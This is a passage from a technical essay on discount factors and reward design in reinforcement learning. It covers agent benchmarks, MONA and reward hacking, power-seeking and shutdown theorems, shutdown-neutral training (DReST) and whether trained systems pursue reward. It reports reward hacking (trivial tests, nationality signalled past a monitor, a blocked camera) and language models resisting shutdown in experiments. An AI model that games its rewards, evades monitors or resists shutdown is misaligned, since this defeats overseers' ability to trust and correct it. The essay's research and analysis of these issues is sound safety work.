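| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

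Discounting shortened responses by 13% to 43% across all 12 pairs of model and test. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points and rose by up to 10, but some of the tests are small. The gain on AIME 2025, for instance, amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems.

Accuracy held up partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model, they tried several discount factors, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lowering γ further reduced accuracy. They also had to limit how far the model could move from a recent copy of itself, because under a discount it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

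### Guessing a number between 1 and 50

Liu and colleagues tested discounting per turn. Their agent had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best method is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. They give the optimum as log₂ 50, about 5.6 turns, but an exact count shows that binary search needs 4.9 guesses on average and never more than six.

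They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters at several discount factors. At lower values, the model took fewer turns, approaching their figure for binary search. In one game, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly worked out that the number was 22. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 repeated a guess and used up ten guesses without finding its number.

A success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at γ = 0.9, and one on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999 the two are worth 0.995 and 0.991, so the agent gains little by finishing sooner. It still has a strong incentive to find the number, since failing is worth 0. Binary search is the best policy at both discount factors, but the agent trained at 0.999 hadn't learned it. The lower γ probably helped by rewarding each small gain in speed during training.

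The same paper also tests changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1, while a right answer still earns 1. Liu and colleagues say that in theory both versions have the same best policy, which is true at γ = 1. But they list γ = 0.9 for their question-answering tasks, where a penalty of −1 shrinks to −0.59 if the agent delays its answer by five turns. An agent that is more likely to be wrong than right can therefore improve its score by stalling. With the negative reward, the agent overused its search tool in one of these tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the choice of rewards, but the discount may have contributed.

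### When discounting removes necessary steps

Discounting was clearly harmful in *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated environment where they carry out requests in apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Automatic checks determine whether a request is complete. Ma and colleagues ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for each newly passed check, with a further reward of 1 for completing the request. They allowed up to 50 turns per attempt and trained models of three sizes, three times each.

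| Model size (parameters) | Jobs completed, γ = 0.95 | Jobs completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The gap for the smallest model is close to the variation between training runs, but the other two gaps are larger. An older algorithm with the same progress rewards also did better without a discount, by 5.5 points at 9 billion parameters and 17 points at 35 billion.

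Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. Each turn the agent adds, whether it is wasted or used to look up something the agent needs, delays every later reward by one turn, and earlier turns lose 5% of the credit for those rewards. When every attempt at a job succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. Recalculating the credit with γ = 1 lowered that to between 5% and 16%.

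They also sorted the jobs by how often agents trained with a standard method completed them.

| Model size and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
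| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The discounted agents took fewer turns at every level of difficulty, and they lost the most accuracy on medium and hard jobs. The larger model lost accuracy on easy jobs too.

A preference for speed may not explain the whole loss. On hard jobs, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with the discount finished about seven turns sooner than the one trained without it, but succeeded half as often. Multiplying each model's success rate by the discount for its average number of turns gives about 0.03 with discounted training and 0.04 without. This estimate ignores the progress rewards and treats failed and successful attempts as equally long, but it suggests that discounted training produced a worse policy for hard jobs even by the discounted score.

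These results are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, who adjusted γ until accuracy no longer dropped. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 turns, about as long as an ordinary AppWorld task and shorter than a hard one. Ma and colleagues reported no results for γ between 0.95 and 1, so a milder discount might have shortened the attempts with less loss of performance.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

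Most of these algorithms use a policy gradient. The model samples a response y to a prompt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in the direction R(y)∇log π(y), where R(y) is the reward, π(y) is the probability of the response, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The adjustment makes the response more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

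Because π(y)∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the average adjustment over all possible responses is

Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y) = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = ∇(expected reward).

So on average the model moves in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Now subtract a number b, called a baseline, from every reward. The average adjustment changes by

−b Σ ∇π(y) = −b∇(Σ π(y)) = −b∇(1) = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline can differ from prompt to prompt, but b comes outside the sum only if it doesn't depend on which response the model sampled.

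A baseline can still make learning much faster by reducing noise. Suppose a model with one parameter gives the right answer with probability 0.25, and ∇log π is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average adjustment is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Rewards | Adjustment after a right answer | After a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
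| 101 and 100 | 75.75 | −25 | 0.1875 |
| 101 and 100, minus a baseline of 100.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.1875 |

With rewards of 101 and 100, each sample moves the parameter far in one direction or the other, and the algorithm needs many samples before the useful 0.1875 can be distinguished from the noise. Subtracting the average reward removes nearly all of this noise. Reward centering likewise helped the learner by subtracting the average, without changing the best policy in a continuing task.

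Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. If the model writes N responses with rewards R₁ to R_N, response i receives the score

(Rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

The algorithm uses this score in place of the reward. If the designer adds 100 to the reward of every response, the mean also rises by 100 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the scores don't change. The constant that human comparisons leave undetermined therefore has no effect on the scores, as long as the designer adds it once per response.

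The group mean includes the reward of the response it is compared with, so it isn't quite a proper baseline. Ma and colleagues note that this only multiplies the average adjustment by (N−1)/N, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged.

When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO pushes towards shorter answers about equally hard however mild the discount is, because it divides by the standard deviation. At γ = 0.9999, three correct answers with 100, 200 and 300 reasoning tokens have rewards of about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and their scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. At γ = 0.99999, the rewards are ten times closer together, but the scores are nearly the same.

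### A constant per token pays for length

The cancellation fails if the designer adds the constant for each token. A response with Lᵢ tokens then gains cLᵢ, the group mean rises by c times the average length, and the difference is

c × (Lᵢ − average length).

The table shows four responses to one prompt, with an average length of 600 tokens. Each number is the reward minus the group mean, before dividing by the standard deviation.

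| Response | No constant | +1 per response | +0.002 per token | −0.002 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Right, 600 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.7 |

With a bonus of 0.002 per token, training favors the long wrong answer most and discourages the short right one. With a penalty of the same size, training barely discourages the short wrong answer. Estimating a separate baseline at each token, which subtracts the bonus expected for the rest of the response, doesn't help, because a response that runs longer than expected would still receive more bonus than the baseline subtracts.

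A bonus per turn works the same way. If an agent gets 0.1 for every valid tool call, ten unnecessary calls earn as much reward as a correct answer worth 1. The survival bonus in Hopper also rewards longer episodes, but Hopper's designers wanted the agent to stay upright for longer.

Response length can affect training even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares the original version of GRPO, which divides each response's contribution to training by its length, with a version that averages over all the tokens in the group. Under the original rule, if two wrong answers both score −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token in a long wrong answer less than each token in a short one. Liu and colleagues removed this length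 bias from the version of GRPO they tested.

Designers can use several explicit methods to get shorter answers. Yang and colleagues describe one that gives no reward to any response over a limit and lowers the limit during training, and another that automatically adjusts the size of the penalty to meet a target length. One method in the comparison of reasoning lengths gives shorter correct answers more weight but keeps the training signal for every correct answer positive. A plain penalty per token can make that signal negative, because a long enough correct answer will get a reward below the group's average.

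### Shortening the horizon on purpose

The discounts described so far were meant to save time. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon for safety instead. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designer wouldn't want. They focus on multi-step hacks, in which one action sets up a reward that a later action collects.

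In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the agent learns to maximize only the reward for the current step, as if γ were 0. A step can be a whole response, so the agent can still plan across the tokens within it. To keep the agent from being shortsighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action seems likely to be later. The agent then learns plans that the overseer can recognize as good, and gains nothing from setting up a trick that is rewarded only in a later step. The learned advantage function in the small grids worked similarly, because each action's score already accounted for the future.

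In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid and correct tests, even if they weren't thorough, and a second reward for code that passed. With ordinary training, the second reward also influenced how the model wrote tests. It learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the second reward affected only the code. The MONA models earned less reward, but their code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and had ten training runs each. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

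In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the rewrites. The MONA models performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

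The third experiment used a small grid where an agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The designers relied on this to limit the agent to one box, but the agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box. The reward for the second box outweighs the step penalty unless it takes 100 or more extra steps, and runs last at most 50.

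*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports neural-network results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

In that test, the approval came from a policy the designers already knew was good, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath tried approval from a trained classifier instead. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be mostly due to too little training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisier, but even with quite inaccurate approval,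 some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

Making the approval independent of what happens next matters more than keeping the horizon short. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer judged each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned even though the horizon was still one step.

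An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They expected MONA agents to earn less reward almost by definition, and didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA also can't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as code that stores the expected answers to the tests. It removes only the incentive to plan ahead that training provides, so a model that seeks reward for other reasons could still plan ahead.

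### Agents that run for days

An agent that works on one job for days may still be in an episodic task. If training gives a reward when the job is done and ignores everything afterwards, the whole job is one episode, even if it takes a million tokens. Long jobs make discounting harder to use, because at γ = 0.95 per turn, a reward at the end of 100 turns has a weight of only 0.006.

Such an agent's work is closer to a continuing task when one job follows another and the results carry over. For example, if an agent maintains a company's software one request at a time, a hasty fix today can make next week's requests harder. When each training run covers a single request, as in the AppWorld experiments, that later difficulty doesn't lower the agent's score. If the designer makes later requests count too, they again need to use a discount or an average in the score.

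Scoring the agent by reward per token over the whole stream of requests would also reverse which constants can be added to the reward harmlessly. Suppose a careful fix takes 3,000 tokens and earns 0.9, while a hasty one takes 1,000 tokens and earns 0.2. For simplicity, assume neither affects later requests.

| Constant added | Careful, reward per 1,000 tokens | Hasty, reward per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
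| None | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 per 1,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 per request | 0.63 | 1.2 |

The constant per token favors longer responses when each request is a separate run, but here it raises both rates equally. The constant per request, which GRPO would cancel, makes the hasty fix the better choice, just as the bonus per decision favored Route A.

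## Shutdown and power-seeking: what the theorems assume about discounting and endings

When later requests count towards an agent's score, the agent loses reward if it is switched off between two requests. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into theorems that cover many reward functions at once in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Like the AIXI proofs about death, their theorems concern agents that already have the best policy, and the conclusions depend on what reward is counted after shutdown.

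### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues consider tasks with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state. They model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. This differs from the endings in the earlier examples because the shutdown state has its own reward, which the agent collects at every step forever.

The theorems define "most" by reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way. One action beats another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of these reassignments strictly favor the first action as strictly favor the second. Suppose an agent can go to any of four states and stay there, one of the four is shutdown, and the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the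 other 18. Each assignment counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

One theorem holds at every discount factor. Suppose going left leads to a room, and going right leads to a room with the same layout plus one more place to stay. For every reward function that makes going left best, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms gives a reward function that makes going right best. The discount factor makes no difference because the agent reaches matching states after the same delay. The theorem requires that the rooms match in this way and that the agent can reach them only by making this choice.

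Under average reward, the route no longer matters, so the theorem needs much less symmetry. If the agent has at least two places where it could stay forever, then for any one of those places, the best policy under most reward functions doesn't stay there. An agent can pass through an ordinary place and move on, but it can't leave shutdown, so policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

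A lower γ makes shutdown more likely to be best when the agent's other options take longer to reach. Suppose shutdown is one step away and three other places are 11 steps away, down a corridor with reward 0. The four final rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best with probability 1 − 0.75γ¹⁰, which is 74% at γ = 0.9, 32% at 0.99 and 26% at 0.999. Under average reward, the probability is 25%.

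For discount factors near 1, Turner and colleagues prove a result about power instead of about which action is best. They define a state's power as

(1−γ)/γ × average of (best discounted value from the state − reward in the state),

where the average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. With independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. But more power doesn't always make an action best. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best only a third of the time, because the alternative leads more directly to most of the same places.

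Blackwell's theorem partly connects the average-reward result to discounting. A list of reassigned rewards is finite, so some γ below 1 exceeds the Blackwell discount factor of every reward function in it. At any discount factor above this γ, every policy with the best discounted value also has the highest average reward. As with the repeating routes, this γ may be extremely close to 1.

### Four places to stay

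If all four places are now one step away and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four. This probability is the same at every γ above 0 and under average reward, and adding a constant to all four rewards doesn't change it.

If shutdown is an ending worth 0, it is best only when the other three rewards are all negative, so adding a constant to those rewards can change whether shutdown is best.

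| Range of the rewards | Shutdown best, with a reward from the same range | Shutdown best, if worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25% | 0% |
| −0.25 to 0.75 | 25% | 1.6% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| −0.75 to 0.25 | 25% | 42% |
| −1 to 0 | 25% | 100% |

The counting argument fails in the last column because it depends on swapping shutdown's reward with the others, and here shutdown always has the same value. The sign of the rewards can then determine whether the agent prefers shutdown, as it did in Martin and colleagues' proofs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats their agent with negative rewards as one way to build an agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

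### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many of the goals an agent might have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals consistent with training. They assume that the agent's learned goal is a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behavior is optimal for it in every state visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible.

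They also assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. The agent then enters an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down. From there, it can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping rewards among unfamiliar states produces another goal compatible with training.

The proof uses places that the agent can keep returning to. Each place has a total weight, which is the sum of the discount weights of all the visits, with a visit on the next step given a weight of 1. If the total is above 1, swapping the rewards of shutdown and that place turns any goal that makes shutdown best into one that favors avoiding it. With n such places, at least n of every n + 1 compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

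Raising γ brings more places into the count. If the agent first reaches a place after 10 steps and can return every 100 steps, the total is

γ⁹ + γ¹⁰⁹ + γ²⁰⁹ + … = γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰⁰).

This is 0.39 at γ = 0.9 and 1.44 at γ = 0.99, so the place counts only at the higher discount factor.

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proof that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward once and nothing afterwards. The table applies both rules to the four places to stay.

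| γ | Shutdown best, paid forever | Paid once, rewards 0 to 1 | Paid once, rewards −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.025% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 25% | 0.000025% | 98.5% |

In this example, a higher γ makes shutdown less attractive only because the agent collects the other rewards repeatedly and shutdown's reward once. If the rewards are negative, a higher γ makes shutdown more attractive for the same reason. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and list this among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

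The assumption has a large effect because training may not determine the sign of the rewards. If the agent trained in a continuing task, a goal with rewards from 0 to 1 and the same goal with 1 subtracted from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, explain its behavior equally well. But if an ending is worth 0, the agent does better to avoid it under the first goal and to reach it under the second. Training with endings would provide some evidence, because an agent that could have ended its runs early but learned to keep going has behaved as if continuing were worth more than 0.

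### What a patient agent would pay

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an argument that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024, which doesn't count reward functions. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about interfering with the button only for its consequences. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects after no press, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

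Thornley also argues that patience makes this problem worse, because a patient agent will accept a larger cost now to influence the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and someone is about to switch it off. Staying on is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ),

so the agent would give up as much as 9 now at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. An agent that maximizes average reward would pay any finite price, since a one-time cost doesn't affect its average. If each step gave −1 instead, the agents would pay the same amounts to be switched off.

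Lowering the agent's discount factor γ would reduce these amounts but also make it worse at long projects. The agent needed γ above about 0.9923 to choose Route B over Route A, and at that discount factor it would give up as much as 129 in reward to keep receiving 1 per step. A reward offset doesn't solve the problem either. An offset of −1 would make this agent indifferent to shutdown, but if its prospects then improved, it would again give up reward to stay on, and if they worsened, it would give up reward to be switched off.

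Thorstad objects that Thornley's setup leaves out the person asking for the shutdown. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI system may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence that something is going wrong. Suppose an agent values continuing at 100, but after a request it believes there is a 2% chance that continuing leads to an outcome worth −10,000. Continuing is then worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −102, so the agent prefers shutdown.

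In that calculation, the agent has to dislike the bad outcome and trust the warning. Thorstad accepts that an agent indifferent to human preferences might still resist, but says that the people making the argument need to show why such indifference is likely. Thornley observes that it is hard to make agents always do what people want, but Thorstad doesn't think this is enough to show that they would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

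### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Similarly, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

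The theorems have little bearing on the third claim. In the example with four places to stay, an agent can avoid shutdown by staying harmlessly in one of the other three. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad points out that their definition of power, roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals, also covers an agent that wants to be in a better position to help people. Disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

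A defender of the theorems can reply that shutdown avoidance would be a serious problem even in a system that does not seek to take over, because people rely on being able to switch off a system that is doing harm, whatever the cause. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance has a place in the argument for catastrophic risk, since it answers the objection that people could turn a dangerous system off. But the argument still needs a separate reason to expect the system to be dangerous. It also depends on the system resisting shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

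Thorstad's other main objection is to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem that holds for every γ implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case we can predict little about what agents will do from the number of states.

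The example with four places to stay has the same weakness. If the designer divides shutdown into three "off" states, each with its own independent reward, the chance that being off is best rises from 1/4 to 3/6. Giving every off state a reward of 0 avoids this problem, because the number of off states then makes no difference. But the result then depends on whether the other rewards are positive or negative, which the counting argument can't determine.

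Thorstad also doubts that training leaves an agent's goals in new situations to chance. A person who has learned not to steal won't become likely to steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new and there are many bad things to do with a snake. Language models also generalize from related cases, so Thorstad considers it implausible that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar themselves call this a simplifying assumption, and Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad concedes that training may include too few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, which would be a more specific reason for concern than the number of possible goals.

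Thorstad doesn't think experiments have settled the matter either. In the most thorough one he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told them to comply, the rates for two fell to 0% and 2%, but the third still resisted 72% of the time. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. None of the trials involved serious harm, so they are little evidence of how a model would behave when continuing would be catastrophic.

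### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well whether a run is long or short, without preferring either length. A reward offset therefore couldn't change this agent's preferences.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for this purpose, called discounted reward for same-length trajectories (DReST). The discount reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and has nothing to do with delay. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, and its reward in each run is

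λ^(n − i/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of earlier runs in the series, n is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. c is the agent's score on the task, m is the best possible score for that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent has chosen a long run eight times and a short run twice. Another perfect long run earns 0.9³ = 0.73, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻³ = 1.37. The agent can't tell which run in the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and then do as well as possible.

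The first tests used small grids with coins. In one grid, a run lasted four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. An agent with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time and collected a coin worth 3. The DReST agent pressed it about half the time, collecting the same coin when it did and a coin worth 2 when it didn't.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent split its choices between lengths, with 1 meaning an even split. In the paper's October 2026 update, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 with two learning algorithms, and the ordinary agents scored 0. An agent that chose one length about 21% of the time would score 0.75. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen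 run length, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so randomizing may have made the DReST agents less dependent on the details of those grids.

The update also replaced earlier language-model results that had depended partly on the order of the answer options. In the new tests, a model could lower the quality of its work to improve its chance of running longer. In one prompt, its work would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of a late shutdown was 35%. The model could raise this chance to 75%, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the score would be lower for both run lengths. The table shows how often models given ordinary training and models trained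 with DReST accepted lower-quality work to influence shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made all four models give something up to influence shutdown less often, but on the main test each still did so at least about two-thirds of the time. The models had trained on choices with certain outcomes, so the test shows that some of the neutrality carried over to choices involving risk. Random answering alone can't explain the drops below 50% in the last column.

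Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect two in a longer one. An agent that chooses at random averages 1.5 coins, and if the longer run offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues would still give this agent a perfect usefulness score, because they compare it with the best possible result for the length it chose. They chose this measure because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this.

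Neutrality also doesn't determine what an agent does when it can influence shutdown without giving anything up. It doesn't rule out creating other agents either, if that would help in runs of every length. The researchers expect exact copies of the agent to be neutral too. They also expect attempts to create other agents to be fairly easy to notice, because a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything extra to hide them.

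### Caring only about the current episode

A designer could also limit how much of the future the agent cares about. If nothing after the current episode counts, an agent has no reason to resist being switched off between episodes. Within an episode of 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, it would give up to 900 units of reward to prevent a shutdown that would cut off the last 900 steps, but only 10 units when ten steps remained. Krakovna and Kramar's argument also weakens near the end of an episode, because places the agent can't reach in the remaining steps no longer count.

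These amounts assume a fixed finishing time. If the agent can prolong the episode and each extra step earns a positive reward, it has the same reason to keep going as the robot in Gao's grid, which never left. A job with a single reward at the end creates a different problem, because the agent loses the whole reward if someone stops it just before it finishes. *Towards shutdownable agents* cites a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to give agents time-limited goals, so that they prefer to shut down after a certain period.

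Shorter episodes reduce what an agent can lose through shutdown, but they also remove its reason to do work that pays off only in later episodes, unless an overseer rewards that work in advance, as in MONA. Splitting training into short episodes helps only if the agent learns to ignore what happens after each episode.

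## Does the training objective tell us what the trained system wants?

Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about a trained network's goals from its training objective, including whether a network trained on short episodes ignores what happens after them.

Some people argue that because training keeps changing a network in the direction that raises its score, the network should, after enough training, act as if it wants a high score. If so, anyone who knew the reward, the discount factor and the treatment of endings could predict a good deal about the system, including whether it would resist shutdown. Alex Turner, also lead author on the power-seeking theorems, rejects this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

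### Reward as a goal or as a cause of habits

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can in similar situations. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it still has no habit of acting in order to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to put trash away.

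Turner thinks the argument from selection supports too many conclusions. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This is the same ambiguity that makes many goals compatible with training. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

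Turner does expect capable agents to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner had also not analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, which is a large gap today because such a model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards.

### Replies to Turner

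Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, objected in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. If the grader and the designer disagree about 2% of answers, a model that always does what the designer wants scores 0.98, and one that always does what the grader wants scores 1. The gap is small, but every round of training favors the second model. Christiano thinks a network could learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

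In a comment, Lukas Finnveden explains why small mismatches may matter more than large ones. If the agent could gain extra reward only by seizing the button, it might never try that during training, so it would never form the habit. But an AI system trained on human ratings can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like, and it will repeatedly find such opportunities through ordinary exploration.

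Steven Byrnes puts more weight on the order in which an agent learns things. Early in training, reward and task completion usually go together, so the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both. An agent that wants the task and understands its situation might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would still soften Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Jacob Cannell doubts that foresight protects the agent, because an agent that can predict how an update will change it can also predict the reward, and would normally pursue it.

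Christiano's argument seems the stronger one for language models trained on code, because tests are often incomplete and the model has a representation of what a test is. It is much weaker for the queue with ten servers, because collecting payment is the task itself and the program has no representation of a grader that it could try to satisfy instead.

### What the convergence theorems cover

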